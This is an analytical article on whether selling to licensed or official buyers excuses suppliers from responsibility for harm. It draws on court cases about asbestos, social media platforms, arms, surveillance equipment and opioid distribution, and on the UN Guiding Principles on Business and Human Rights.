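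In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court sided with a jury that had found an asbestos broker partly at fault, even though its customer, Johns-Manville, was one of the largest and most experienced asbestos manufacturers in the country. The court held that selling to an expert buyer does not by itself excuse a supplier. The supplier must also have actually relied on the buyer to warn people, and that reliance must have been reasonable.

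This rule does little to help arms makers because it is about warnings. A foundry worker who is warned about dust can put on a mask, but a warning from a bomb's manufacturer would do little for a family whose house is about to be bombed, and the air force dropping the bomb already knows that it kills. The family would object to the decision to supply that air force at all, which is closer to what section 390 of the Restatement covers. That section makes suppliers liable if they know or have reason to know that the recipient is likely to use the product in an unreasonably dangerous way. Showing that the buyer is an expert does not rebut that claim, because experts can still use a product recklessly.

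### Ordinary supply and *Twitter v. Taamneh*

In 2017 an attacker acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that the companies had knowingly let ISIS use their platforms to recruit and raise money. The family relied on a 2016 amendment to the Anti-Terrorism Act, which covers anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

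The Court accepted that the companies knew they were playing some part in ISIS's activities, but held that this was not enough, because aiding and abetting means conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in a particular wrong. Judges weigh knowledge and assistance together, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. People who deliver mail that happens to help criminals are not to blame. By contrast, in *Halberstam v. Welch*, the 1983 case that Congress had named as its model, a court held a woman liable for a killing her partner committed during a burglary, because she had kept the accounts of his burglary business for years.

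The justices thought the platforms were more like the mail. ISIS used services that were open to everyone, the companies gave it no special treatment, and nobody alleged that the attacker had used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court called the companies' relationship with ISIS "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". The plaintiffs mostly complained that the companies had failed to act, but could not identify any duty to cut off customers after discovering illicit use. The Court reasoned that if companies were liable whenever they knew about wrongdoers and failed to stop them, any communications provider could be liable for any sort of wrongdoing by its users.

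The Court reasoned similarly two years later in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had accused American gunmakers of aiding dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that an ordinary merchant is not liable for every criminal misuse of his goods just because he knows some will occur. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the gunmakers had assisted, and the Court again treated their failure to police dealers more strictly as a failure to act. The distinction between ordinary and culpable supply goes back at least to the 1940s, when the Court cleared suppliers of illegal distillers in *Falcone* but not a morphine wholesaler in *Direct Sales*.

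These rulings protect ordinary supply regardless of the buyer's reputation. ISIS used the platforms in *Taamneh*, which screened little or no content before users posted it. The platforms won partly because they paid so little attention to who their users were. A firm that relies on the legitimate-customer defense, by contrast, claims that it examined and approved its customer. If it also tailors the product, trains the customer's staff and maintains the equipment for ten years, the relationship is not passive. The justices in *Taamneh* separately considered a claim that Google had reviewed and approved ISIS videos in order to share advertising revenue. They rejected it because the plaintiffs did not specify how much money, how many accounts or what sort of videos were involved, so a better-documented claim of the same kind could still succeed.

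### A ministry under a militia's control

The lawsuit over Iraq's health ministry tested how the law treats suppliers whose dealings with an official buyer are less ordinary. Pillard (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, described the allegations in *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited*. From 2004 onward, drug and medical equipment companies allegedly won contracts by paying bribes, typically 20 percent of the contract price, and by adding free goods that fighters could sell on the black market. This allegedly benefited Jaysh al-Mahdi, the militia that controlled the ministry. Its flag flew at the entrance to the headquarters where the companies' agents completed their contracts, and there were "Death to America" slogans in the halls.

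On paper, the buyer was clearly legitimate. It was a national health ministry, and the militia's political allies had consolidated their control of it after winning seats in a parliamentary election. The contracts went through the ministry's procurement process, according to *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Ltd*, the 2020 ruling in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case. The court also held that the ministry was an independent intermediary, which broke the causal link between the companies and the attacks. In Hart and Honoré's argument, the stranger with the petrol breaks the causal link in the same way.

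The appeals court disagreed in 2022. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Taamneh*, and in January 2026 the appeals court reached the same conclusion. Pillard accepted that companies are not liable for helping terrorists passively in the ordinary course of business. But these companies had allegedly known where the bribes were going and repeatedly structured their deals in unusual and unlawful ways. She called the attacks "a natural and virtually inevitable consequence" of such help. Judges assume at this early stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and no court has found that the companies did any of this.

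The ruling does not make suppliers liable for everything they know about a customer. In a later case about the October 7 attacks on Israel, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted it when rejecting claims that two cryptocurrency platform operators had aided Hamas. The court held that general knowledge that help was going to a terrorist organization was not enough. A drug company that had sold the Iraqi ministry the same medicine at the listed price, without bribes or free goods, would have had a much better defense, even if its agents had seen the same flag.

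### What *Cisco v. Doe* decided

Falun Gong members sued Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, in 2011, alleging that it had designed and built much of the Golden Shield, a surveillance system the Chinese authorities wanted for tracking the movement's followers. According to their complaint, Cisco's marketing materials promised to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong, its engineers in San Jose kept supporting and expanding it, and the authorities used it to identify, arrest and torture thousands of people. The Associated Press reviewed a 2008 Cisco presentation claiming that the company's products could identify over 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web. Cisco called the allegations unfounded and offensive, according to AsiaOne's *US Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong*. If the allegations are true, the buyer used the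 system for the purpose the seller had advertised.

On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court ended the case without deciding whether the allegations were true. Most of the claims relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' suits over violations of international law but does not itself create a right to sue. The Court held, six to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue under the statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that such cases inherently involve foreign policy and that Congress should decide who can sue. Without a right to sue over the abuses themselves, the plaintiffs could not use the statute to sue anyone for helping with them. The Court also held, eight to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which covers anyone who "subjects" a person to torture, does not cover those who aid the torturer.

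Having a government as its customer helped Cisco, but only indirectly. Barrett observed that even suits against American companies generally require courts to examine terrible acts by foreign nations or individuals. A dissenting judge in the lower court had warned that ruling against Cisco would require finding that the Chinese Communist Party and China's security ministry had broken international law. These are reasons for American judges to stay out, and they would apply even if Cisco had known about every arrest. Sotomayor replied that the United States had already publicly condemned the persecution and that China had not objected in court.

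The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) describes the ruling as largely ending such suits in federal court. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which had filed a brief urging this outcome, welcomed the end of a threat of "massive liability" for abuses by third parties. But the majority did not find that the Chinese authorities were a proper customer or that Cisco was blameless. A company that cites the case can show that one kind of lawsuit against it will fail, which is the narrowest sense in which a seller might claim to have met its responsibility.

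Cisco did not dispute before the Court that international law recognizes liability for aiding and abetting. The majority left in place the assumption that people can sue under the 1789 statute for three offenses recognized in the eighteenth century, including piracy. Congress can still create broader liability for suppliers, as it did for terrorism in a 2016 amendment. That amendment lets American victims of the Iraqi militia sue the companies that supplied the ministry. Congress has not passed an equivalent law for people who say that a foreign government tortured them with an American company's help.

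## What do critics say the defense leaves out?

The deciding question in the Cisco case was who may sue. Most critics of the legitimate-customer defense ask what a seller ought to do, whether or not anyone can sue it, and they usually base their answers on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). John Ruggie, a political scientist, drafted the Principles as a UN special representative. They apply to every company, whatever its size, industry or ownership.

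### A responsibility separate from the state's

Under the Principles, a company should respect human rights whether or not governments do their part, and obeying national law is not enough. This contradicts premise 3 of the defense, which shifts the fault to the buyer or to the regulator that approved the sale. If a government fails in its duty by licensing a reckless sale, the manufacturer that relied on the license can still have failed in its own duty to respect human rights.

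A company meets this responsibility mainly through continuing due diligence. It assesses the harms it might be involved in, acts on what it finds, tracks whether its response works, and tells outsiders what it has done. It should repeat the assessment before a new relationship or a major decision, when conditions change, and periodically throughout the relationship. The checks Leonardo described to Amnesty, by contrast, come before a sale. The United Nations text counts state bodies among a company's business relationships, so a missile maker's due diligence should cover the air force that fires the missiles.

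The Principles are not law and create no new obligations under international law, but Baydas (2025) writes in *Human Rights Due Diligence Within the Arms Industry* that a valid export license does not shield an arms company from civil or criminal liability. The Lieber Institute's *The Role of the Private Sector in Ensuring Respect for IHL* adds that the laws of war may bind companies indirectly, through the national legislation that implements them. Careful due diligence helps a company show that it took reasonable steps, but under the Principles, companies should not assume that it will clear them of liability.

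### Causing, contributing and being linked

Ruggie (2016) explained in a letter that a company can be involved in harm in three ways, each with a different responsibility. Suppose again that the pesticide factory dumps its residue into a river. The factory causes the pollution. The wholesaler contributes to it if, for example, it pushes the factory to take more of the chemical than the plant can safely handle. If the wholesaler only sold the chemical, it has not contributed, but its product still links it directly to the harm.

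| Position | What the company should do | Does it owe victims a remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| Contributes to the harm | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains | Yes |
| Is directly linked to the harm | Use its leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails | No, though it may choose to help |

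A wholesaler with little leverage over the factory might offer to help with waste disposal, or agree with other suppliers to make the same demands. Before ending the relationship, it should consider whether doing so would hurt people. This condition gives some protection to a company selling medicine to a ministry like Iraq's. If the wholesaler stays while the dumping continues, it should be able to show what it is doing about it, and has to accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

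Critics say the legitimate-customer defense leaves out the possibility that a seller that did nothing wrong still has a responsibility to act.

### How a seller can move along the scale

In *Business & Human Rights in the Arms Trade*, a May 2026 draft brief for institutional investors, the law professor Tara Van Ho places the three positions on a continuum and gives five factors that decide where a company stands. She applies the continuum to the makers of tanks and aircraft and to companies that supply militaries with chips, cloud services or AI.

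She starts with power and independence. A company may have power over the harm itself, over the party doing it, or over the conditions that make it likely. It is independent if it can end the harm, or its own part in it, without needing anyone else to act. A company with a great deal of both is probably causing the harm, and one with little of either is at most linked to it. Most suppliers fall somewhere in between, and then three more factors matter:

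- **Severity:** the worse the harm, the faster and more effectively the company has to use its leverage.
- **Predictability:** a company should foresee whatever adequate due diligence would have revealed.
- **Mitigation:** the more a company does to prevent the harm, the more likely it is to be only linked to it.

BAE Systems had more power over the Saudi air force than a firm that sells it tires, because BAE supplied training and maintenance staff and could withdraw them. Air strikes on hospitals are severe, and further strikes were predictable after the first credible reports. The remaining question is what BAE did to mitigate the harm. Van Ho would expect an arms company to train its customers to use weapons properly, limit what it sells them according to their record, give people a way to report misuse, and write large financial penalties for misuse into its contracts. BAE has not said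 publicly which of these measures, if any, it applied to Saudi Arabia.

Van Ho argues that a company's responsibility can also grow if it fails to act when it should, until it owes reparations that it did not owe at first. The Principles give her some support, because they count omissions among a company's activities. Amnesty International reasoned similarly about Raytheon after the Faj Attan strike, writing that the company could be said to be contributing to the harm, given how long both the abuses and the business relationship had lasted.

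The five factors have no fixed weights, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether the same supplier is contributing to harm or only linked to it. A bombed family's claim to a remedy depends on the answer. The scale is more useful for showing a supplier which way it is moving. A company that receives a third credible report of misuse and changes nothing is moving toward contribution, even if nobody can say exactly when it starts contributing.

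### The buyer after the sale

A buyer's papers describe the buyer only at the time the seller checks them. Between 2012 and 2014, France delivered 191 Sherpa armored vehicles and several dozen of another type to Egypt, all made by Renault Trucks Defense. According to Amnesty International, the French authorities said the vehicles were for the Egyptian defense ministry to fight terrorism in Sinai. From December 2012, the vehicles appeared in footage of police operations in Cairo. Some carried the markings of interior ministry forces, and they were used in crackdowns that killed or injured thousands of people.

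The vehicles had passed from one ministry to another. Checking the defense ministry's identity would not have prevented this diversion, but later checks might have. Deliveries continued into 2014, long after anyone could see in the footage where earlier vehicles had gone. Volvo Group, the manufacturer's parent company, told critics that the sales had complied with export controls.

Critics still see some value in checking a buyer's record. Van Ho gives companies screening questions, such as whether the customer has invaded another state in the past 15 years or faced credible accusations of war crimes. She chose 15 years because the average peace agreement lasts 14. For signs of repression she looks back 20 years, since new democracies are most likely to fail in their first two decades. If the answer to a question is "yes", the sale can still go ahead, but the seller needs to do closer due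 diligence and take serious measures to reduce the risk. The answer would be "yes" for many recognized governments with valid permits.

Insulation made by the Danish company Rockwool, or by its Russian subsidiary, lines 31 Russian warships. Insulation is not a weapon, and a navy is an official buyer. Van Ho (2026), in *Enforcing International Humanitarian Law Through the Business Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, asks whether the company had a responsibility to keep the insulation from the navy before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Her brief for investors includes a hypothetical case in which a state invades a neighbor in 2014, buys a part for its warships in 2017 and invades another neighbor in 2022. She counts the 2017 sale as an adverse impact on human rights because it made the second invasion more likely.

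### Who judges the buyer

Often the buyer or one of its allies decides whether the buyer is legitimate. Van Ho does not think either can judge this credibly, because states have a poor record of judging their own conduct. The Saudi-led coalition's investigations of its own air strikes in Yemen are an example.

The government that issues the export license may not be neutral either. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector*, an August 2022 note, explains that many states use arms exports as a tool of diplomacy. They want their allies to be well armed and want to be the ones supplying them. Officials with those aims have a reason to find an ally an acceptable customer, and courts can rarely overrule them. A French appeals court ruled that licensing decisions were "not detachable from French foreign policy", so it could not review them.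 Dutch and Spanish courts turned away human rights groups because the licenses did not affect the groups directly enough.

Amnesty advises arms companies not to rely only on their home states, the warring parties or those parties' allies, but also to consult international organizations, independent military experts and people in the country concerned. Van Ho would always treat reports from the International Court of Justice, the Red Cross and the UN's human rights office as credible, but not everything from the UN's political bodies, such as the General Assembly. She has no neat list for other sources, so a company has to decide for itself which newspapers and campaign groups to believe, since these can be wrong even though they have no sale or alliance to protect.

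Van Ho makes an exception when a company's home government forces it to supply a customer. In that case, the company need not put its own assessment first. The exception doesn't cover licenses, which permit a sale without requiring it.

### Who writes the rules

Arms firms cite their compliance with export rules that their industry has some influence over. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights describes a "symbiotic relationship" between arms companies and the officials who oversee them. Governments depend on the companies to equip their own forces, some legislators have arms factories in their districts, and senior defense officials later take well-paid jobs in the industry. The Working Group concludes that these ties can lead states to approve exports that carry serious risks to human rights.

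This explains why a license might be unreliable but does not show that any particular license was. Regulators also need to hear from people who understand the equipment. The objection is strongest when a company lobbies for looser rules and then cites its compliance with them. Amnesty therefore asks companies not to lobby for looser licensing where that could lead to more abuse. It saw the complaints by Airbus and Leonardo about Germany's halt to Saudi arms sales as this kind of lobbying.

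Van Ho suggests that firms lobby in the other direction. She agrees that regulation should be enough for such a heavily regulated industry, and says it would be if states did their job. She promises that if licensing authorities publish their criteria and reasons, and consistently meet their own human rights duties, she will revise her guidance in 2031 and tell companies which countries' licenses they can rely on.

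### Waiting for proof

Some sellers defend a customer by pointing out that nobody has proved it guilty. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt because it judges a finished act and may imprison someone for it. A supplier, by contrast, is deciding whether to send the next shipment. Suppose the evidence suggests a 40 percent chance that an air force is bombing hospitals on purpose. That is too weak to convict a pilot, but a manufacturer that ships another thousand bombs despite it is taking an appalling risk with other people's lives.

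Van Ho wants companies to act on credible allegations. The allegation must come from a credible source and pass what she calls the "laugh test", meaning that it is not so outrageous as to seem improbable. This low bar would catch some innocent customers. Van Ho asks companies first to take measures to reduce the risk, such as pausing deliveries, and wants faster results when the risk is more severe. If every allegation ended a contract instead, a hostile government could disarm its neighbor by spreading plausible rumors.

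Licensing rules can also set too high a threshold for refusing an export. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reads the Arms Trade Treaty as allowing a government to approve an export if it judges that the specific arms carry no clear risk of use in serious violations, even when nobody disputes that the buyer is committing violations with other weapons. A firm is therefore mistaken to treat the license as proof of good conduct.

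### Selling only to states that obey the laws of war

A careful arms firm might accept all this and adopt a stricter rule, selling only to states that comply with international humanitarian law, the rules on how armies may fight. Van Ho replies that this "starts the analysis at the middle". Humanitarian law applies once an armed conflict exists, so a firm could follow the rule without considering how the war began or whether its customer is the aggressor. An army can invade a neighbor and still follow the rules on prisoners and targets. Van Ho also asks who decided that the state complies, and by what standard of proof.

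If the firm adds that it will sell only to victims of aggression, she asks what it has planned for after the war, when the weapons may reach another party to the conflict or the police may inherit them. She then imagines a customer that is a victim of aggression, obeys the laws of war, has a strong human rights record and has a plan for justice after the conflict. She suggests that no such customer exists.

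The joke is a little unfair to the firm, which has to sell to somebody or leave the business. Van Ho thinks states should invest in their own defense, and her screening questions allow sales to imperfect customers under close supervision. But she knows of no arms company that meets its responsibilities, and a standard that no firm has met gives little guidance on which firms are doing better. In her article on Rockwool, she also raises the concern that companies may not be equipped to enforce the laws of war. A firm could fairly cite that as a reason to want better regulators, but it would hardly justify skipping its own checks.

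### Sovereignty, missing information and competition

Thales and other arms companies object that controlling how a state uses the weapons it buys would violate its sovereignty. Amnesty International answers that sellers should set conditions before the sale. A contract can require the buyer to obey human rights and humanitarian law, allow regular reviews, and let the seller suspend deliveries if the buyer breaks its terms. A government exercises its sovereignty when it accepts or refuses such a contract.

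Amnesty points out that large arms companies already do something similar to prevent bribery. They vet contractors, audit them, and limit contracts to about two years so that they can repeat the checks. Lockheed Martin has said that it would rather give up business than risk breaking anti-corruption laws. The comparison is imperfect, because a sales agent is easier to replace than a customer like Saudi Arabia and anti-bribery rules are legally binding. Amnesty sees the industry's response to those rules as evidence of what legislation can achieve.

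Companies also say they lack the information to judge what customers do. Baydas replies that arms sales often come with years of training, maintenance and upgrades, through which the seller learns a good deal about how the customer operates. Sellers can also write a duty to share information into the contract. Some have instead agreed to secrecy. When Amnesty asked Renault Trucks Defense for details of the Egyptian sale, the company replied that its contract obliged it to keep them confidential.

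This answer works better for fighter jets than for small components, because a chipmaker may have no contact with the army whose drone contains its chip. Van Ho still holds such companies responsible for predictable diversion, since they can often prevent it more cheaply than anyone else by controlling distribution and tracking their products. She excuses a company only if the diversion was so improbable, which she compares to the casino robbery in *Ocean's 11*, that no reasonable precaution would have stopped it.

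The complaint about competition is harder to answer, because a careful company can lose sales to a careless one if due diligence is voluntary. Baydas responds that the responsibility applies anyway, and that due diligence reduces legal risk and appeals to investors and employees. The second point is doubtful as a general rule, because if due diligence were reliably profitable, more arms companies would probably have adopted it. A law that binds every competitor would be a better solution, but Europe has only partly adopted this approach. Since 2017, France has required large companies to publish and carry out plans for preventing serious abuses. But the plans cover subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, not the armies that buy the companies' products, and Amnesty found that the first plans from Thales and Dassault Aviation gave little detail.

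In 2022 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights expected a European Union directive on due diligence to cover the arms sector. Baydas reports that the directive, adopted in 2024, left the sector out on the ground that export controls already regulated it. European lawmakers thus accepted much the same argument as arms firms that say a license is enough. They also left careful firms exposed to the competition that the industry complains about.

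Some companies have acted without such a law. In early 2024 the Japanese trading conglomerate Itochu ended a memorandum of understanding with Elbit Systems, one of Israel's largest arms makers, although it had entered the agreement at the request of Japan's defense ministry. Baydas describes this as a response to the International Court of Justice's order that January in South Africa's genocide case against Israel. The order imposed provisional measures, which come before any decision about guilt, so Itochu did not wait for proof or treat its own government's approval as settling the matter. A conglomerate can give up one arms partnership more easily than a specialist manufacturer can lose its main customer, so Itochu's decision is better evidence that companies are free to withdraw than that most arms firms could afford to.

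### Execution drugs and control after delivery

Suppliers' remaining reply is that they have no control over goods after the sale. Drug companies faced this problem when American prisons used their products to execute people. The prisons were state institutions carrying out lawful sentences, so they were legitimate customers by the usual tests of legal status and official permission. The drug industry also works under strict licensing, but the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights notes that the industry has accepted its own responsibility under the Guiding Principles.

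In 2011 the European Commission restricted exports of certain drugs used in executions. Over the following years, more than 50 healthcare companies voluntarily went further, according to Amnesty International. Some refused to sell to prisons that might use the drugs for lethal injections. Others sold only through selected wholesalers, who had to promise not to resell the drugs to prisons. The companies monitored distribution, audited the wholesalers and warned that they would cut off any who broke the agreement. In 2019, Amnesty credited these measures and a campaign by the British group Reprieve with drying up the supply of execution drugs across the United States.

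None of the companies could take back a vial that was already on a prison's shelf, but they controlled the next delivery, and that was enough because prisons had to keep buying the drug. Arms makers have the same control over customers who need more bombs, spare parts and maintenance. The drug companies had some advantages over arms makers, though. European law partly supported them, and prisons presumably bought very little compared with hospitals, so refusing them cost little. An arms maker that cut off an air force might lose one of its largest customers.

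The restrictions did not end executions. Some states switched to other drugs or methods, and some concealed where they got their chemicals. In 2018 Tennessee electrocuted two men, the first people executed that way in the United States since 2013. The companies had stopped contributing, which is the first step expected of a contributor under the Guiding Principles, but their leverage was limited because prisons had other ways to carry out executions. An air force that depends on one manufacturer for spare parts has fewer alternatives, so that manufacturer has more leverage than the drug companies had.

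## When have sellers to licensed or official buyers been held responsible?

The companies that cut off execution drugs did so largely by choice. Other sellers kept supplying licensed or official buyers until a court or regulator had to decide whether the buyer's status excused the seller. The outcome usually depended on what the seller knew about the buyer and what it did beyond filling orders.

### Sugar for distillers and morphine for a doctor

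Twenty-two illegal stills operated around Utica, New York, in the late 1930s. Prosecutors charged 68 people with conspiring to run them, including five dealers who had sold sugar, yeast or tin cans that ended up with the distillers. A jury convicted all five. The evidence against them was mostly rising sales and conversations with people involved in the stills. One dealer, a grocer named Alberico, had refused a distiller credit, saying "I could not trust you, because your business is too risky."

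An appeals court threw out the five convictions in an opinion by Learned Hand, the judge who required that a helper want the crime to succeed. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result on narrow grounds in *United States v. Falcone* (1940). A conspiracy is an agreement, and a dealer who doesn't know that his customer has agreed with others to commit a crime can't have joined the agreement. The Court did not decide whether the dealers were guilty of aiding the distilling itself, because prosecutors had not charged them with that.

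The dealers could hardly have called their customers legitimate, but like the platforms in *Taamneh*, they won anyway.

Direct Sales Company, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, had a customer who looked much more legitimate. John Tate was a physician in Calhoun Falls, South Carolina, a town of about 2,000 people. He and the company were both registered under the Harrison Narcotic Act, the federal drug law of the time, and he ordered morphine on official forms. He then supplied it to addicts and dealers.

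According to trial testimony, the average American physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets of morphine a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940, Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets, about 180 times as much morphine as an average practice would have used in that time. By late 1939 the company was sending him 5,000 to 6,000 tablets a month. Prosecutors calculated that this was 400 average doses a day, or one for every five people in town. The tablets' strength was another clue, because half a grain was a common dose for addicts but more than doctors usually gave at once.

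The company had also received a warning. The U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina's *United States v. Direct Sales Co* (1942) describes how a federal narcotics agent visited in August 1936 and showed the company's officers a list of 204 physicians convicted of narcotics offenses. The company's records revealed that 55 of them were its customers, though doctors could order narcotics from more than 1,350 wholesalers across the country. The officers replied that they had sold only to registrants on order forms and had no way of knowing what became of the drugs.

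The company did agree to some changes, but they did little to reduce what Tate could buy. It stopped advertising lots of 5,000 tablets but kept the lots of 500 and 1,000. When the government asked it to end its discounts on narcotics, it lowered the list price by the same amount. It also promised to sell no more than 1,000 half-grain tablets on one form. In June 1939 Tate asked for 1,100 tablets on a single form, and the company shipped 1,000 and told him to order the other 100 separately. It attached a red sticker suggesting that he plan ahead and take advantage of discounts. Over the next thirty days he ordered 6,000 half-grain tablets, more than in any other thirty-day period.

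A jury convicted the company of conspiring with Tate, and in 1943 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the verdict. Justice Wiley Rutledge contrasted morphine with sugar. Almost anyone may buy sugar for almost any reason, so a large order proves little about the buyer. The lawful market for morphine is small and its size is fairly well known, so orders far beyond it have few innocent explanations. Evidence that would only raise suspicion about a sugar dealer can therefore prove that a morphine dealer knew of the buyer's illegal purpose.

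Conspiracy requires an intention to further the crime as well as knowledge of it, and Rutledge inferred that intention from the company's sales methods. Discounts can increase demand for sugar but not the medical need for morphine, so a wholesaler that promotes morphine in bulk is mostly creating illegal demand. The company also profited from sales that it knew depended on Tate's illegal trade. Rutledge added that a seller might escape a conspiracy charge after a few careless sales, or even after a long series of sales to a buyer it knew was breaking the law, if it did nothing to encourage those sales.

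The company's last argument was almost exactly the legitimate-customer defense. It said that it had done its full duty once it had a signed order form, and that what the doctor did with the drugs was not its concern. Rutledge answered that this view would protect a wholesaler who signed a contract with a doctor to supply morphine for illegal sale, as long as the doctor used the right forms. Heckler & Koch's employees helped shape false certificates, whereas Tate's forms were genuine and the drug company only showed him how to get more morphine with them.

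### Licensed pharmacies and suspicious orders

American law now requires drug distributors to look for the kind of evidence that convicted Direct Sales. Anyone who makes, distributes or dispenses prescription opioids must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and distributors may sell only to registered customers. A distributor that shows its customer had this license has therefore shown only that it met the first condition for selling.

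Distributors must also run a system that detects suspicious orders, including those that are unusually large or frequent or that depart from the customer's normal pattern. They must report these orders to the DEA, which can combine them with reports from elsewhere in the supply chain, as no single distributor can. After reporting an order, the distributor can refuse to ship it, or it can investigate and ship only if it establishes that diversion is unlikely.

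The size of an order can matter more than the pharmacy's license. In 2016, Eric Eyre reported in the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* that wholesalers had shipped nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills over two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 392 people. That is about 31 pills per resident per day. The pharmacy must have had many customers from elsewhere, and a distributor could have seen this by comparing its own invoices with the town's census population.

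The D.C. Circuit's *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017) concerned a wholesaler that had a detection system but often ignored it. In 2008 the DEA accused Masters of failing to report suspicious orders from internet pharmacies. The company settled for $500,000 and promised to do better. It installed a program that held any order that broke a pharmacy's usual pattern or pushed its monthly total above the highest of the past six months. Staff then had to call the pharmacy for an explanation, check it independently, and get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the most recent month.

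Masters' staff often did none of this. They released held orders without a recorded phone call, deleted some, and cut others down until they looked normal. Cutting an order hid from the DEA that the pharmacy had tried to buy too many pills, though it may also have kept some off the street. When staff did ask questions, they accepted almost any answer. One pharmacy said it served two small nursing homes, and nobody recorded the homes' names or how many residents they had. Another said it was in a building with 60 doctors, and nobody asked what the doctors specialized in. Staff approved many orders with a note that they were shipping "with reservation".

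The files also contained warnings unrelated to order size. At one pharmacy, customers paid cash for 85 percent of their controlled drugs. Another told Masters that controlled drugs made up 30 percent of its prescriptions when its own records showed nearly 70 percent. A third paid Masters $39 for oxycodone that insurers would reimburse at only $32, which made sense only if the pharmacy had another way to make money.

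An administrative law judge held that Masters, a drug distributor, had to report an order only if it thought diversion was likely. The head of the DEA overruled her because suspicion requires much less evidence than likelihood, and revoked the company's registration. Masters argued in the D.C. Circuit that the rules did not require it to investigate its customers, only to make a good-faith inquiry into whether they were registered and to report orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern. The court replied that unusual size, frequency and pattern were only examples of what makes an order suspicious. Otherwise, a distributor that knew a customer was diverting drugs could stay silent as long as the orders looked ordinary. The court let the DEA's decision stand.

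Losing a registration is a regulatory penalty, and the court did not decide whether Masters was to blame for any overdose. It also did not decide how much investigation the law requires before a distributor can ship a suspicious order, because the revocation was based on Masters's failure to report such orders. A distributor that reported and refused to fill every held order would not have needed to investigate them.

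### The Huntington litigation

McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) supply about 90 percent of the opioids distributed in the United States. They agreed to pay up to $21 billion to resolve thousands of lawsuits by state and local governments, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A settlement does not test the defense, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and uncertainty of so many trials. But the sum suggests the distributors did not expect their customers' licenses to protect them everywhere.

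The city of Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County stayed out of the national settlement and went to trial in 2021. They argued that the distributors had created a public nuisance, which in West Virginia means an act or condition that unlawfully harms an indefinite number of people. They asked for about $2.5 billion for prevention, treatment and recovery. Over 10 percent of the area's nearly 150,000 people were or had been addicted to opioids.

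In July 2022 Judge David Faber ruled for the drug distributors in an opioid trial. He found that doctors prescribing in good faith had determined how many pills the companies shipped (Insurance Journal, 2022). AmerisourceBergen, one of the distributors, welcomed the decision and said that supplying government-approved drugs to licensed health care providers could not be a public nuisance (ABA Journal, *Federal judge rules for drug distributors in opioid trial*).

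Faber had accepted most of the legitimate-customer defense. He held that the law required distributors only to avoid supplying pharmacies that were essentially an arm of the illegal market, and he found no evidence that they had supplied any. He thought the case failed because nobody had shown that the distributors' own pharmacy customers had diverted pills. He also held that doctors who overprescribed, pharmacists who filled the prescriptions and people who diverted the pills had broken the causal link between the shipments and the epidemic.

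The total volume was less damning than in Kermit or Calhoun Falls. The three companies shipped 51.3 million opioid pills to pharmacies in the area between 2006 and 2014, or about 38 a year for each resident. That is a lot, but some patients legitimately take several a day, and an average doesn't show which orders a distributor should have stopped. The companies' treatment of individual pharmacies was better evidence.

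Each company set a monthly limit for every pharmacy and held orders that exceeded it. AmerisourceBergen's limit was three times the pharmacy's recent monthly average, and Cardinal's was four times the average for pharmacies of the same size. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders above the limit from one pharmacy in Cabell County and reported 16 of them to the DEA.

The companies also raised the limits often, and a higher limit meant fewer orders to review. AmerisourceBergen raised one pharmacy's limit because the pharmacy mainly sold opioids, and within a year the DEA had blocked it from buying them. An AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that they were close to their limits so they could request an increase before their orders had to be reported to the DEA. McKesson staff described that company's increases as "almost automatic", although it had tightened its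 procedures by 2013. Other employees of the companies testified that they had carefully investigated requests for higher limits.

In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit threw out Faber's judgment in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025). The distributors had argued that they only needed to make sure they sold to "legitimate" pharmacies. The judges disagreed, holding that distributors have a continuing duty to look for signs of diversion in each order, however respectable the pharmacy. They reasoned that by the time a pharmacy is plainly working for the illegal market, much of the damage has already happened.

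The Fourth Circuit also reopened the question of causation. Under West Virginia law, another person's act does not excuse a careless defendant who could reasonably have foreseen it. The top 1 percent of prescribers in Cabell County accounted for over 40 percent of its opioid pills in some years. Two doctors there, Deleno Webb and Philip Fisher, together prescribed more than 24 million pills before losing their licenses. The distributors never dealt with either man, but they had access to data that would have identified such prescribers, and one pharmacy emailed AmerisourceBergen a list that included both names. A supplier that could have noticed prescribing on that scale has a weaker case for blaming the doctor.

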